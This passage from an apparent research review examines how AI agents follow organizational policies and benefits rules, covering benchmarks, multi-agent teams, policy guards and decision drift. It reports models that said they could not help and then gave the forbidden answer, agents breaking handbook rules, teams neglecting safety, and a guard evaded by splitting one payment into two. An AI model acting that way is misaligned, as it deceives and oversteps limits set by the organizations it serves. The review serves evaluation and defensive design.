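The models did nearly everything the organization wanted but rarely enforced its limits. The abstract gives the 13% to 40% range for adversarial requests, but the detailed results show that it applies to the plain ones, which makes the finding worse. The models probably complied because there is nothing wrong with most of these requests in general. A model learns in training to compare cars when asked, and a line in its instructions has to overcome that habit. In most of their failures on disguised requests, commercial models said they could not help and then gave the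 forbidden answer.

The models tested date from 2025 or slightly earlier and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, which they considered realistic for a chatbot, and at that setting it had the lowest scores on forbidden requests. The percentages are probably out of date. Strict scores on HANDBOOK.md have risen since June, and because a strict pass requires the agent to avoid every forbidden action in the task, the rise suggests that newer models are better at avoiding forbidden actions.

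Choi and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model more firmly to refuse made almost no difference. Adding a small separate model to screen each request raised the rate of correct responses to plain forbidden requests to about 97%, but it also blocked nearly two-thirds of the permitted requests that looked forbidden. In a benefits office, that could mean turning away people with unusual but valid claims. Training was more promising. One model had refused none of the disguised requests in one industry. After training on the other seven industries, it refused about 60% of them and still answered most permitted requests. Models can apparently learn to respect organizations' limits in general, without training on each organization's rules.

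### Sharing a job among several agents

A large manual can be divided among several agents, so that one calculates income, another decides who belongs to the household and a third writes the notice. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a risk in this arrangement. They compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, who each built one part of a program.

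In the main experiment, the program had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on this data, so the agents had to choose which to favor. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

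Three of the five models chose much less safely in teams than as single agents. The team's safety score was 59 points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6. With the other two models, it was about 1 and 5 points lower. More capable models had larger gaps in this task but not in a second one, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. A model's record as a single agent, or even as a team on a different task, therefore predicts poorly how a new team will behave.

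Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. It shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs alike in these three behaviors, so the behaviors account for about 84% of the gap.

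Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since rewriting other agents' work can do damage too. But a problem that falls between two tasks may then be no agent's responsibility. In the Tennessee mix-up that merged two families into one household, an agent that only calculated income might see unfamiliar names in the file and leave them to the agent in charge of household membership.

Having agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most dependable solution was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's files. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. In the recommender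 task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

The study covers only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved applying a manual to cases. Another Claude model labeled the agents' behavior. It was given the outcome of each run, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap consistently for only one model. Still, the remedy is easy to copy. An organization that divides a manual among agents could make one of them responsible for whether the whole decision is right and give it the power to stop that decision.

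### How far to trust the scores

Surge AI has a commercial interest in the results of HANDBOOK.md. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, data companies have moved toward selling environments in which agents practice by trial and error, and the HANDBOOK.md tasks suit such practice as well as testing. A test that leading models fail helps advertise these environments. However, the grading leaves little room for opinion, because anyone can download the tasks, read the criteria and run the programs. Sierra has nearly the opposite interest, since it sells customer service agents, yet its banking test produced similarly low scores in early 2026.

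The larger concern is that the rise in scores from 22% to 52.3% might come partly from practice on this type of task. Surge AI published all 65 tasks with their criteria, and the altered rules protect only against memorizing the base handbooks. A developer could train on the published tasks or similar ones, deliberately or not. Surge AI trained a model on another of its own benchmarks, which tests work with PDF documents, and reported that the model also improved on a separate test of professional work. Gains from such practice would still be useful to an organization with a similar handbook, but less so to one whose manual works differently. The best evidence that the progress is general is that the top score in the banking test also doubled in 2026.

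Another objection is that strict grading is too harsh. All criteria count equally, so an attempt fails for a missing phrase in a template just as it does for a wrongful dismissal. An organization running its own test would do better to report forbidden actions separately from omissions, because it can usually repair an omission later.

Strict grading can also be wrong. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its airline policy bans changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a passenger first and then change the flight. Cao found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like this, and the test accepted only one of several defensible answers. Three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. GPT-5, the strongest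 of the three, lost the most from the seven tasks. Without them, it would have scored 64.5% instead of 60.0%. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised the tasks, they allowed upgrading first in one task and forbade it in another, without changing the policy.

Other tests have had more faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page that ranks agents on the 50 tasks from 2024, reports that 24 have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of customer service agents with emotional customers, corrected 101 of its 580 tasks before release.

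Panavas and colleagues ran models on each HANDBOOK.md task repeatedly and revised any grading criterion that a model could not meet by following the handbook correctly. This was reasonable, but the people who built the tasks also judged whether they were fair. If the share of unfair tasks were the same as Cao found, and the leading models had failed all of them, those models would have passed about 61% of the fair ones. If the share were as high as in the original airline tasks, bad grading could in principle account for nearly all the failures. The published examples make that unlikely, since no reading of the handbooks would excuse the dismissal or the expired lab result. An outside audit like Cao's could show how many of the failures come from bad grading.

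HANDBOOK.md also lacks a human baseline, so nobody knows what share of its tasks a competent employee would pass. The closest check in a comparable test is in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, where a person using the same software tools completed selected tasks that every model had failed on every attempt. This shows that those tasks were possible, but not how well people do on average. Surge AI has the experience to produce a human baseline, as it recruited and checked the participants for one in an Anthropic research project.

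People might do worse than the strict standard suggests. Many employees would hesitate to refuse a vice president, and Tennessee's Medicaid workers overlooked evidence that was in the file. But employees have advantages that the test removes. They know which colleague is the controller, they can ask questions, and they have usually worked with the same handbook for months. A fair study would need both experienced staff and new staff who read the handbook for the first time within the same hour. An organization could run a small version by giving a few dozen past cases to its employees and to an agent, and grading both on the same criteria.

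## Using language models to write and check rules

An organization can also combine code with language models. A model can draft code from the manual for people to correct and approve, and ordinary software then decides the cases. Alternatively, an agent can handle each case while a guard, a check outside the agent, blocks or corrects its actions before they take effect. Either way, someone still has to translate the rules correctly, and models make translation mistakes that are easy to miss.

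### Drafting code from benefits manuals

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports the methods and scores of four experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states between June 2024 and February 2025. They tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at the time. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of mistakes is still useful.

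In the first experiment, the models answered questions such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?" without being given any documents. Two graders, who were not experts in state policy, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged just over 4 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. They were least current when a question stated an income and asked whether it was low enough to qualify.

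In the second experiment, GPT-4o could retrieve passages from the official manuals as it answered 19 questions about each of twelve state programs. Average accuracy was above 4 for every program, but completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. When the researchers asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria, GPT-4o replied that applicants had to be between 53 and 59, fit for work and enrolled in a voluntary employment program. It had evidently retrieved a passage about that program and presented it as the general rule. Another problem was that some pages of California's Medicaid plan were scans with revoked policies crossed out by hand, and software that extracts the text could easily keep a crossed-out rule.

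The third experiment is more relevant to writing code. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find the rules in a manual, its results were unreliable, so they wrote a template with a blank for each rule, such as the income limit for each family size. GPT-4o then filled in the template for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income or asset limits right from memory, but filled in nearly everything correctly when given passages from the manuals. One exception was how long Georgia approves a household for. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and GPT-4o gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the blank empty.

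In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant policy excerpt and had it write a program that determines who must register for work to receive SNAP in Georgia. With short instructions, it produced a program that crashed because it used the applicant's school status without ever collecting it. The researchers also had it write a summary, then pseudocode, then the program, but it lost details at each step. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59, the pseudocode exempted every caretaker regardless of whom they cared for, and the final program didn't run. A single, very detailed set of instructions worked best, but the resulting program was still only "partially correct". The researchers had no test cases from policy experts and judged the programs by inspecting them.

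GPT-4o could therefore fill in a structure that people had built, but could not reliably build one. This suggests a cautious division of work in which policy staff write the template once, a model fills in each year's figures and cites a source for each, and a person checks every figure against its source.

Newer models answer benefits questions better, and Vals AI's SNAP test, described earlier, is the closest recent counterpart to Georgetown's first two experiments. There is less new evidence on translation into code. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger built a test of how well models write Catala code from French tax law and concluded that automating the work looks feasible. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), ChatGPT-5 drafted rules from Article 6 of the GDPR (the European Union's privacy law), which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. Lawyers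 and specialists in PROLEG, a Prolog-based language for legal rules, then reviewed the drafts.

ChatGPT-5's mistakes were subtler than GPT-4o's. Its rules on consent required people to give consent freely and be able to withdraw it, but left out the requirement to ask for it in clear language, separately from other matters. Its rule on contracts added compliance with the GDPR's general principles as a condition. Those principles apply to every use of personal data, so including them in one rule could suggest that they don't apply under the others. The reviewers cataloged such problems but didn't count them, so the study gives no error rate.

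### Code that runs but is wrong

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) describes asking ChatGPT-4 to translate four short English rules into a formal logic written in the programming language Wolfram Language. All four translations ran, but three encoded the wrong rule. Such errors are more dangerous than a crash, which at least alerts developers.

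One rule required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room. ChatGPT-4 wrote a function to check people against the rule, but it returned "true" for everyone, including Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond. "True" was correct for the other three test people, so the error was easy to miss. Another rule required a manager's secretary to write down the manager's duties. ChatGPT-4 wrote in its notes that Laura would have no such duty because Dave was not a manager, but its code gave her one.

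The third mistake was in a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would compute a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station. The fourth translation, of a rule that every man must run, gave the right result but did not check that the person was a man.

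Wiles accepted the three wrong translations at the time and noticed the errors only while preparing the 2026 paper. The model was a version from January 2024. The study covered one session and four rules, with the author as judge, so it can't measure how often such errors occur, but it shows how a careful reviewer can miss them. Using a better model doesn't remove that problem.

The reporting rule from earlier sections could go wrong in the same way. A program that stopped benefits for every household would pass any number of tests in which the household had reported late without good cause. To catch this error, a reviewer needs pairs of cases that differ in one fact and should have different outcomes, such as two households that reported late, only one of them with good cause. Somebody other than the program's author should work out the expected answers, as with code written by a human programmer.

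### A spending rule as a guard

Panavas and colleagues recommended guards after watching agents find rules in a handbook and then break them. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, present a method from IBM, called ToolGuard, that compiles a policy into such guards before the agent starts work. Take the rule that expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval:

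1. A model reads the policy and the list of the agent's tools, and matches each rule to the tools it restricts. The spending rule belongs to the tool that pays an expense. The tool that looks up an expense doesn't need it.
2. A model writes a short piece of code for that tool, which developers can read and test.
3. Developers connect the code to the tool, so that every payment the agent proposes goes through it.
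4. When the agent tries to pay an expense, the code runs first. It either lets the payment through or blocks it and returns an error message, and the agent can then ask a manager for approval.

The guard might look like this in pseudocode:

```
TOOL    pay_expense(expense_id, amount, approved_by)

GUARD   before pay_expense runs:
          if amount > 5,000 and approved_by is not a manager:
              block, and return "Policy violation:
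              expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval"
          otherwise, allow
```

Step 4 doesn't use a language model, so the guard always returns the same result for the same call, no matter how long the agent has been working or who has told it to hurry.

The code also has gaps that are hard to see from the one-sentence rule. An agent could pay a $7,500 expense as two payments of $3,750, and the guard would allow both. The guard also relies on the agent to enter the right approver. In the HANDBOOK.md test, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook a junior analyst's message for the finance controller's. It would presumably have entered the controller as the approver, and this guard would have allowed the payment. A better guard would look up the approval in the company's own records, but that works only if managers record approvals in a system it can check.

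The rule in that test also covered only *unexplained* expenses. The guard above doesn't check for an explanation, so it would block an expense that has a good one. A programmer could require the explanation field to be nonempty, but an agent can fill it with anything. The programmer could instead have someone judge the explanation.

### A second model that reads the conversation

Zwerdling and colleagues reported "encouraging preliminary results" on the airline tasks from τ-bench, but later tests found a serious weakness. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two-thirds of the requirements in the airline's policy concern procedure. For example, the agent must offer insurance and get the customer's explicit confirmation before it books a flight. ToolGuard's code can access the details of the proposed booking but not the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer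 agreed.

Kang and colleagues' own guard, PolicyGuard, is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. Before each tool call that would change a record, it goes through a checklist for that tool and marks each requirement as met or not met. If any requirement is not met, it blocks the call and tells the agent what to do next, such as asking about insurance. Another model generates the checklists from the policy in advance.

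The researchers compared both guards on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. These are the shares of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate actions. With Sonnet 4.6, it raised success from 96% to 100% on tasks where the agent should refuse, but lowered it from 50% to 19% on tasks where the agent should act. PolicyGuard reached 100% on the refusal tasks with every agent and didn't reduce success on the others. It needed to see the conversation, though. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required an action.

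PolicyGuard's designers reported these results themselves. A gain of six points amounts to only three tasks. Some of the airline tasks depend on the policy gaps that Cao found, so a few of the "wrong" blocks may be defensible, but the loss with Sonnet 4.6 is too large for that to explain.

PolicyGuard has drawbacks. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a rival guard that uses no model at run time, rebuilt PolicyGuard and found that using it on every call increased running time by 74%. PolicyGuard also brings back the variability that compiled rules avoid, because a language model makes each judgment. To help prevent excessive blocking, *NOMOS* lets an organization run a guard on transcripts of past work before switching it on. Staff can then see which actions the guard would have stopped and how many of them were legitimate.

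### Leading the agent through a procedure

A guard that checks only actions may intervene too late. If a caseworker must interview an applicant, request missing documents and wait for a reply before refusing benefits, an agent can make a mistake long before it proposes a refusal. The same researchers therefore built PolicyGuide, which they describe as guidance for the whole workflow (Kang, Yu and Hwang, *POLICYGUIDE*, 2026).

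A model first turns the policy into a graph. Each point is a step, such as identifying the customer or running a test, with a condition that shows when the step is complete. Lines between the points show what comes next in each situation. The researchers checked the graphs against the policy but didn't edit them. A second model runs before the agent answers each customer message. It starts from the last recorded position in the graph, moves past the steps the agent has completed to the first incomplete one, and instructs the agent to do it. Ordinary code stores the position, so neither model has to keep track of it.

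With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, the average share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62 across three types of customer service:

| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Most of the gain came from telecom, where agents help customers fix their phone service, while retail hardly improved. More than half of the requirements in the telecom policy must be met in a set order, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. An organization can therefore roughly estimate how much a workflow graph would help by counting its rules that depend on order.

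The graph helped most when a separate checker used it. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.25 without help and 0.33 with the graph in its instructions. Adding a checker raised the score to 0.35 when the checker had the policy text but no graph, and to 0.68 when it had the graph. Agents apparently need an external checker to track where they are in the policy, and the checker needs a clear graph to do this well.

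*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage using JourneyBench, a test that generates customer support scenarios from graphs of business rules. It compared an agent whose instructions stayed the same throughout with one that had explicit control over its progress through the policy. Across 703 conversations in three areas of business, the controlled design followed policy significantly better, and it let the small model GPT-4o-mini outperform the more capable GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that giving an agent this kind of control may be cheaper than using a better model.

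PolicyGuide is weaker than a true guard because it blocks only the first unauthorized action after each customer message. It then sends the agent a correction, but an agent that ignored the correction and repeated the action before the customer's next message would succeed. For a payment or a dismissal, an organization would want a compiled guard as well.

### Standards and hidden facts

Some rules are hard to turn into code because they call for judgment. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes trying code first and passing whatever the code can't decide to a language model with written instructions. Experts correct the model's answers, and once there are enough corrected examples to make a rule precise, it can be moved into code.

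Suppose an office that applies a "good cause" standard finds that it has always accepted a hospital stay covering the whole reporting period. Code can safely accept that reason from then on, but it should send all other reasons to a person, because rejecting them automatically would replace the standard with a fixed list.

Other violations happen because the agent and the guard lack a fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which is actually a planning document with pay guidance. The human resources department put it there temporarily, and only its own staff and managers may read it. Nothing in the file's name or the folder reveals this, so the agent shares all three files.

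Wu and Gong, at the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The researchers had deliberately removed every sign of the restriction, so the models weren't ignoring a rule they had read. Better instructions or a stronger model would not have supplied the missing fact.

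Their solution, Sentinel, connects the guard to the organization's records. When the agent proposes to share a file, Sentinel makes a temporary copy of those records, applies the change to the copy and checks the result against seven conditions, including that no restricted document reaches anyone outside its permitted audience. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only the content.

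Wu and Gong present this as a result from a favorable setting, and the setting was very favorable. They wrote the records themselves, and the seven conditions cover exactly the eight kinds of violation in the test. In a real company, someone who puts a pay document in the wrong folder may also have failed to label it. Incorrect records are worse than missing labels. A guard connected to TennCare's database would have enforced the wrong Medicaid category recorded for Michael Hill.

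The same limitation applies when encoded rules check a written decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* works through a notice that ended the SNAP benefits of a one-person household in San Diego County because its income was too high. Software extracts the reason from the notice, finds the matching rule and takes the figures from the hearing record. Earnings of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 total $2,678.41, which is above the $2,082 income limit, so the notice agrees with the rule. But the check would give the same result if the agency had entered another person's unemployment benefits.

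### Comparisons on the same cases

The best way to choose between these designs would be to test code, a language model and a combination of the two on the same cases. A few researchers have done something close to this.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared eight language models with a system from their company, Aethis, in which models write the rules and ordinary software runs them. The 225 scenarios cover two requirements of British immigration law, an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews and equipment, and an invented insurance policy. Many involve exceptions to exceptions, where a person is exempt from a requirement unless something else cancels the exemption.

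In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failures ten more times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong, each time rejecting someone or something that qualified. When they told it to consider each exemption separately, it made only four errors of this kind but wrongly approved 20 other cases. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared under the same model name, and on 20 harder insurance scenarios GPT-5.4 matched the Aethis system's perfect score.

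The Aethis system also scored 225 out of 225 in the main test, but the answer key came from its own encoded rules, so this shows only that the software ran the rules consistently. A more informative comparison used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks by other researchers. The system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. However, the company chose the nine tasks, and part of GPT-5.4's deficit came from the format of the prompts.

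Two other studies compared language models working alone with combined designs. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested conversations about eligibility for several overlapping benefits. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses people who qualify or accepts people who don't. GPT-4o scored 35.7 alone and 55.6 when it first wrote a program from the rules and used it to guide its questions. When the program needs a fact that the user hasn't given, the agent can ask for it. This would help with the schoolgirl's earnings in the earlier SNAP example if the program included the exclusion for students.

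*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) also has a model translate the rules into code. A second model reviews the code for up to ten rounds. For each case, a model then answers the factual questions that the code needs answered. In one case, a government agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model working without the code noticed the disclosure and found the agency compliant. The code required that people be able to check the information at any time, so a model was asked about the date, and its answer revealed the violation.

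This design beat competing methods by 3.1 to 12.3 F1 points on European and Korean rules about AI and privacy. It gained only 1.3 and 1.4 points of accuracy on US telemarketing and tax rules. The advantage evidently depends on the rules, and where it is that small, an organization might reasonably decide the extra code isn't worth maintaining.

The comparison closest to a benefits office's work is jcatster7's *benefits-as-code*, a public repository that accompanies a paper submitted to the 2026 EAAMO conference. It contains 199 test cases for six US programs, including 44 for SNAP and 40 for Medicaid. The Rust and Python versions of the rules agree to the cent on all 199. The repository also stores 21,492 answers from three small language models, tested under four conditions with three prompt wordings. Its overview gives no accuracy scores for the models, but anyone can rescore their answers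 with the supplied program. Updating the rules from 2025 to 2026 changed who qualified in three cases and the amounts in another 30, so an answer from memory can be out of date within a year.

The encoded rules are the answer key here too, so a model's answer that differs from the code's counts as wrong even if the code misstates the law. The match between the Rust and Python versions doesn't rule this out, just as agreement between human coders doesn't. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found the same problem throughout earlier work, which took its correct answers from the encodings themselves, from experts, or from another program. Comparing programs can still expose mistakes, though not ones that every program shares. When the designers of Catala compared their version of French family benefits with the official simulator, the two matched, and the comparison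 revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca.

Benefits agencies already have a more independent source of answers in their hearing decisions, because an official who did not help write the code has established the facts and applied the law. An agency could run its code, an agent and a combined system on a few hundred of those cases and count each one's errors. Hearings cover only disputed decisions, so the agency should add a random sample of ordinary cases and have two experienced workers decide each case independently.

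## How interpretations drift

A comparison on past cases shows how a system behaves on the day of the test. A year later, a household with the same income and hospital letter might get a different decision. One possible reason is a deliberate rule change, made and dated by someone with authority. For example, if the agency has raised the reporting limit from $1,500 to $1,700, a household with an income of $1,620 no longer has to report.

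Interpretive drift happens when staff or software start applying a rule differently to the same facts without anyone having decided to change it. An office has drifted if it accepted a twelve-day hospital stay as good cause in March and refuses the same stay in September under the same manual. Drift differs from random variation between runs, which has no direction. An agent that accepts the hospital stay in 14 of 20 runs in both March and September hasn't drifted, but the household's benefits depend on luck both times. A single run on each date can't distinguish drift from random variation, so an organization has to run the same case several times on each date.

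### How encoded rules drift

Unchanged code will decide the same recorded facts the same way for decades, but the rules and systems around it change. If the $1,700 limit takes effect on April 1 and the programmers install it on April 20, the software enforces a repealed rule for nineteen days. A county may write its own temporary correction and forget to remove it after the state fixes the original. The vendor that runs the online application form may keep a separate copy of the limit and not update it, so households on $1,620 still see instructions to report.

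Staff can also change what a rule means without changing the code. In the earlier pseudocode, a good-cause entry of "undecided" puts a case on hold. Staff with a growing pile of held cases may learn that entering "yes" clears them. After a year, "yes" might mean little more than "probably fine". Rerunning the stored cases would not reveal this, because the records contain the "yes" and the program handles it correctly.

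The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, documented a costly example in *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* (2021). Under the older pension rules, some married women with small pensions of their own were entitled to an increase when their husbands reached pension age. From March 2008 they no longer had to claim it. But the pension department's computer system relied on staff to set a reminder on the wife's file and later act on it, and staff often missed one of these steps. Some widows and people over 80 missed increases too. The department estimated in 2021 that it had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total, with some errors going back to 1985. Two women with the same entitlement could receive different pensions because an official had set a reminder on only one of their files.

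### The same question asked twice

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing around it has changed. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this on 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. Each question had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put every question to three models 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to zero.

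| Model | Questions on which the model named different winners |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that doesn't allow a temperature of zero, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This instability is hard to catch in ordinary review because a supervisor who sees only one answer will find it well reasoned.

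Judges disagreed on these questions, and the models are now old, so the rates are probably far lower for routine benefits cases today. Newer models still vary. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment* (2026) ran 70 prompts five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of them and cited a different passage on 23, so an office could get the same decision twice with different reasons. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), models labeled documents to determine who could see them, and between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed over five identical runs. That is at most about 5%, but Claude Opus 4.8's labels led to 34 privacy violations in one run and 57 in another.

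A model can give different verdicts on the same case even when its temperature is zero and its version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four models under these conditions as judges of chatbots' answers, repeating every judgment ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the test. One likely cause is that cloud servers process many customers' requests together, which can change rounding errors in the calculation, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

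The variation was concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Its overall ranking of the chatbots barely moved. A benefits office could similarly see a steady approval rate every month while chance decided the borderline cases. The office can look for these cases by running every case several times and sending those with mixed answers to a person. Taking the majority answer instead would hide that the case was close.

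### The same facts in different words

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes how a model reads a text. The researchers gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance contracts and asked, in nine wordings, whether the policy covered each loss. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. One wording ended in "yes or no?", another in "no or yes?", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was covered.

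Each of the 15 models was asked about 138 scenarios, with the question worded nine ways. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, and five of those were GPT-4's. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is *not* covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could have kept rephrasing the question until they got it.

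Most of these models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so the results provide little evidence about current agents. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because some judges and scholars had argued that reading vast amounts of text makes a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. They also describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others, which found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to wording when it used reasoning, though its answers still didn't closely match people's judgments.

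Small effects of wording matter more when a system handles many cases. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used models to rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other action or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Differences between groups of writers were at most half a percentage point, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed nearly all of the instability. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged material factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but the instability persisted in the rewrites that neither had flagged.

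Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This removed most of the gaps by education and social class in GPT-4o-mini's decisions but didn't make individual decisions more stable. Choosing a different model may help more. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* compared legal questions written in expert, calm and distressed language, and the effect of the wording ranged from almost none to significant across three frontier models. An office could run the same comparison with letters from its own clients.

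### How steady people are

Human decision-makers also vary, sometimes more than models. In an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, 61 US federal judges decided whether a car accident fell under Kansas law, which capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. Half of the scenarios used Wyoming's bright-line rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used a South Dakota standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges had done so 52% of the time.

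With two possible answers, 52% is close to chance. Posner and Saran point out that judges who departed from the expected answer under the standard may have been using the discretion it gave them. That explanation is weaker for Wyoming's rule. People also make simple mistakes. In an earlier experiment, which *Judge AI* (2026) revisits, three judges voted to reverse a conviction even though their written reasons supported upholding it.

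Replacing several people with one model can change how an organization reads a rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They all agreed where the grading regulation was explicit. On a point it didn't address, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models graded in or near the majority's range and none consistently adopted the minority reading. If an exam board switched to a model, the minority reading would disappear without anyone having rejected it.

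None of these experiments measures drift in one person over time. To do that, an office would have to give caseworkers their own old files to decide again, disguised so they wouldn't recognize them, and such data are scarce. Human drift probably spreads more slowly than a model's. If one of forty caseworkers becomes stricter about good cause, about one household in forty is affected, but when a vendor upgrades a model, every household's case goes to the new version on the same day.

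### Upgrades, memories and long conversations

Upgrades can happen without notice. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's repeated errors on the invented spacecraft law, described in the previous section, disappeared within about a month under the same model name. The change was an improvement, but an applicant wrongly refused in March would have been approved in April with no change to the law. Many services also offer a name that always points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name for its main system and didn't log which version answered in the main runs, though a separate check that day did record it. An agency that didn't log the version could not tell later whether a change in its decisions came from the model.

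Agents can also keep notes on earlier cases and consult them later. A note that the office accepts any hospital stay as good cause may have been wrong when it was written, or may remain in use after a memo ends the practice. *STALE* (2026) tested whether agents notice that a stored memory is no longer valid, and every model scored well below 60% overall.

Other material in the context can also affect an answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label contracts and varied how many answers it requested at once and in what order. One such variation changed 15 of 90 labels from Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model. Nine of the new labels corrected an error, three introduced one, and three replaced one wrong label with another. An agent that works through a day's cases in a single conversation accumulates far more material, including its own earlier decisions.

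### When agents copy a broken rule

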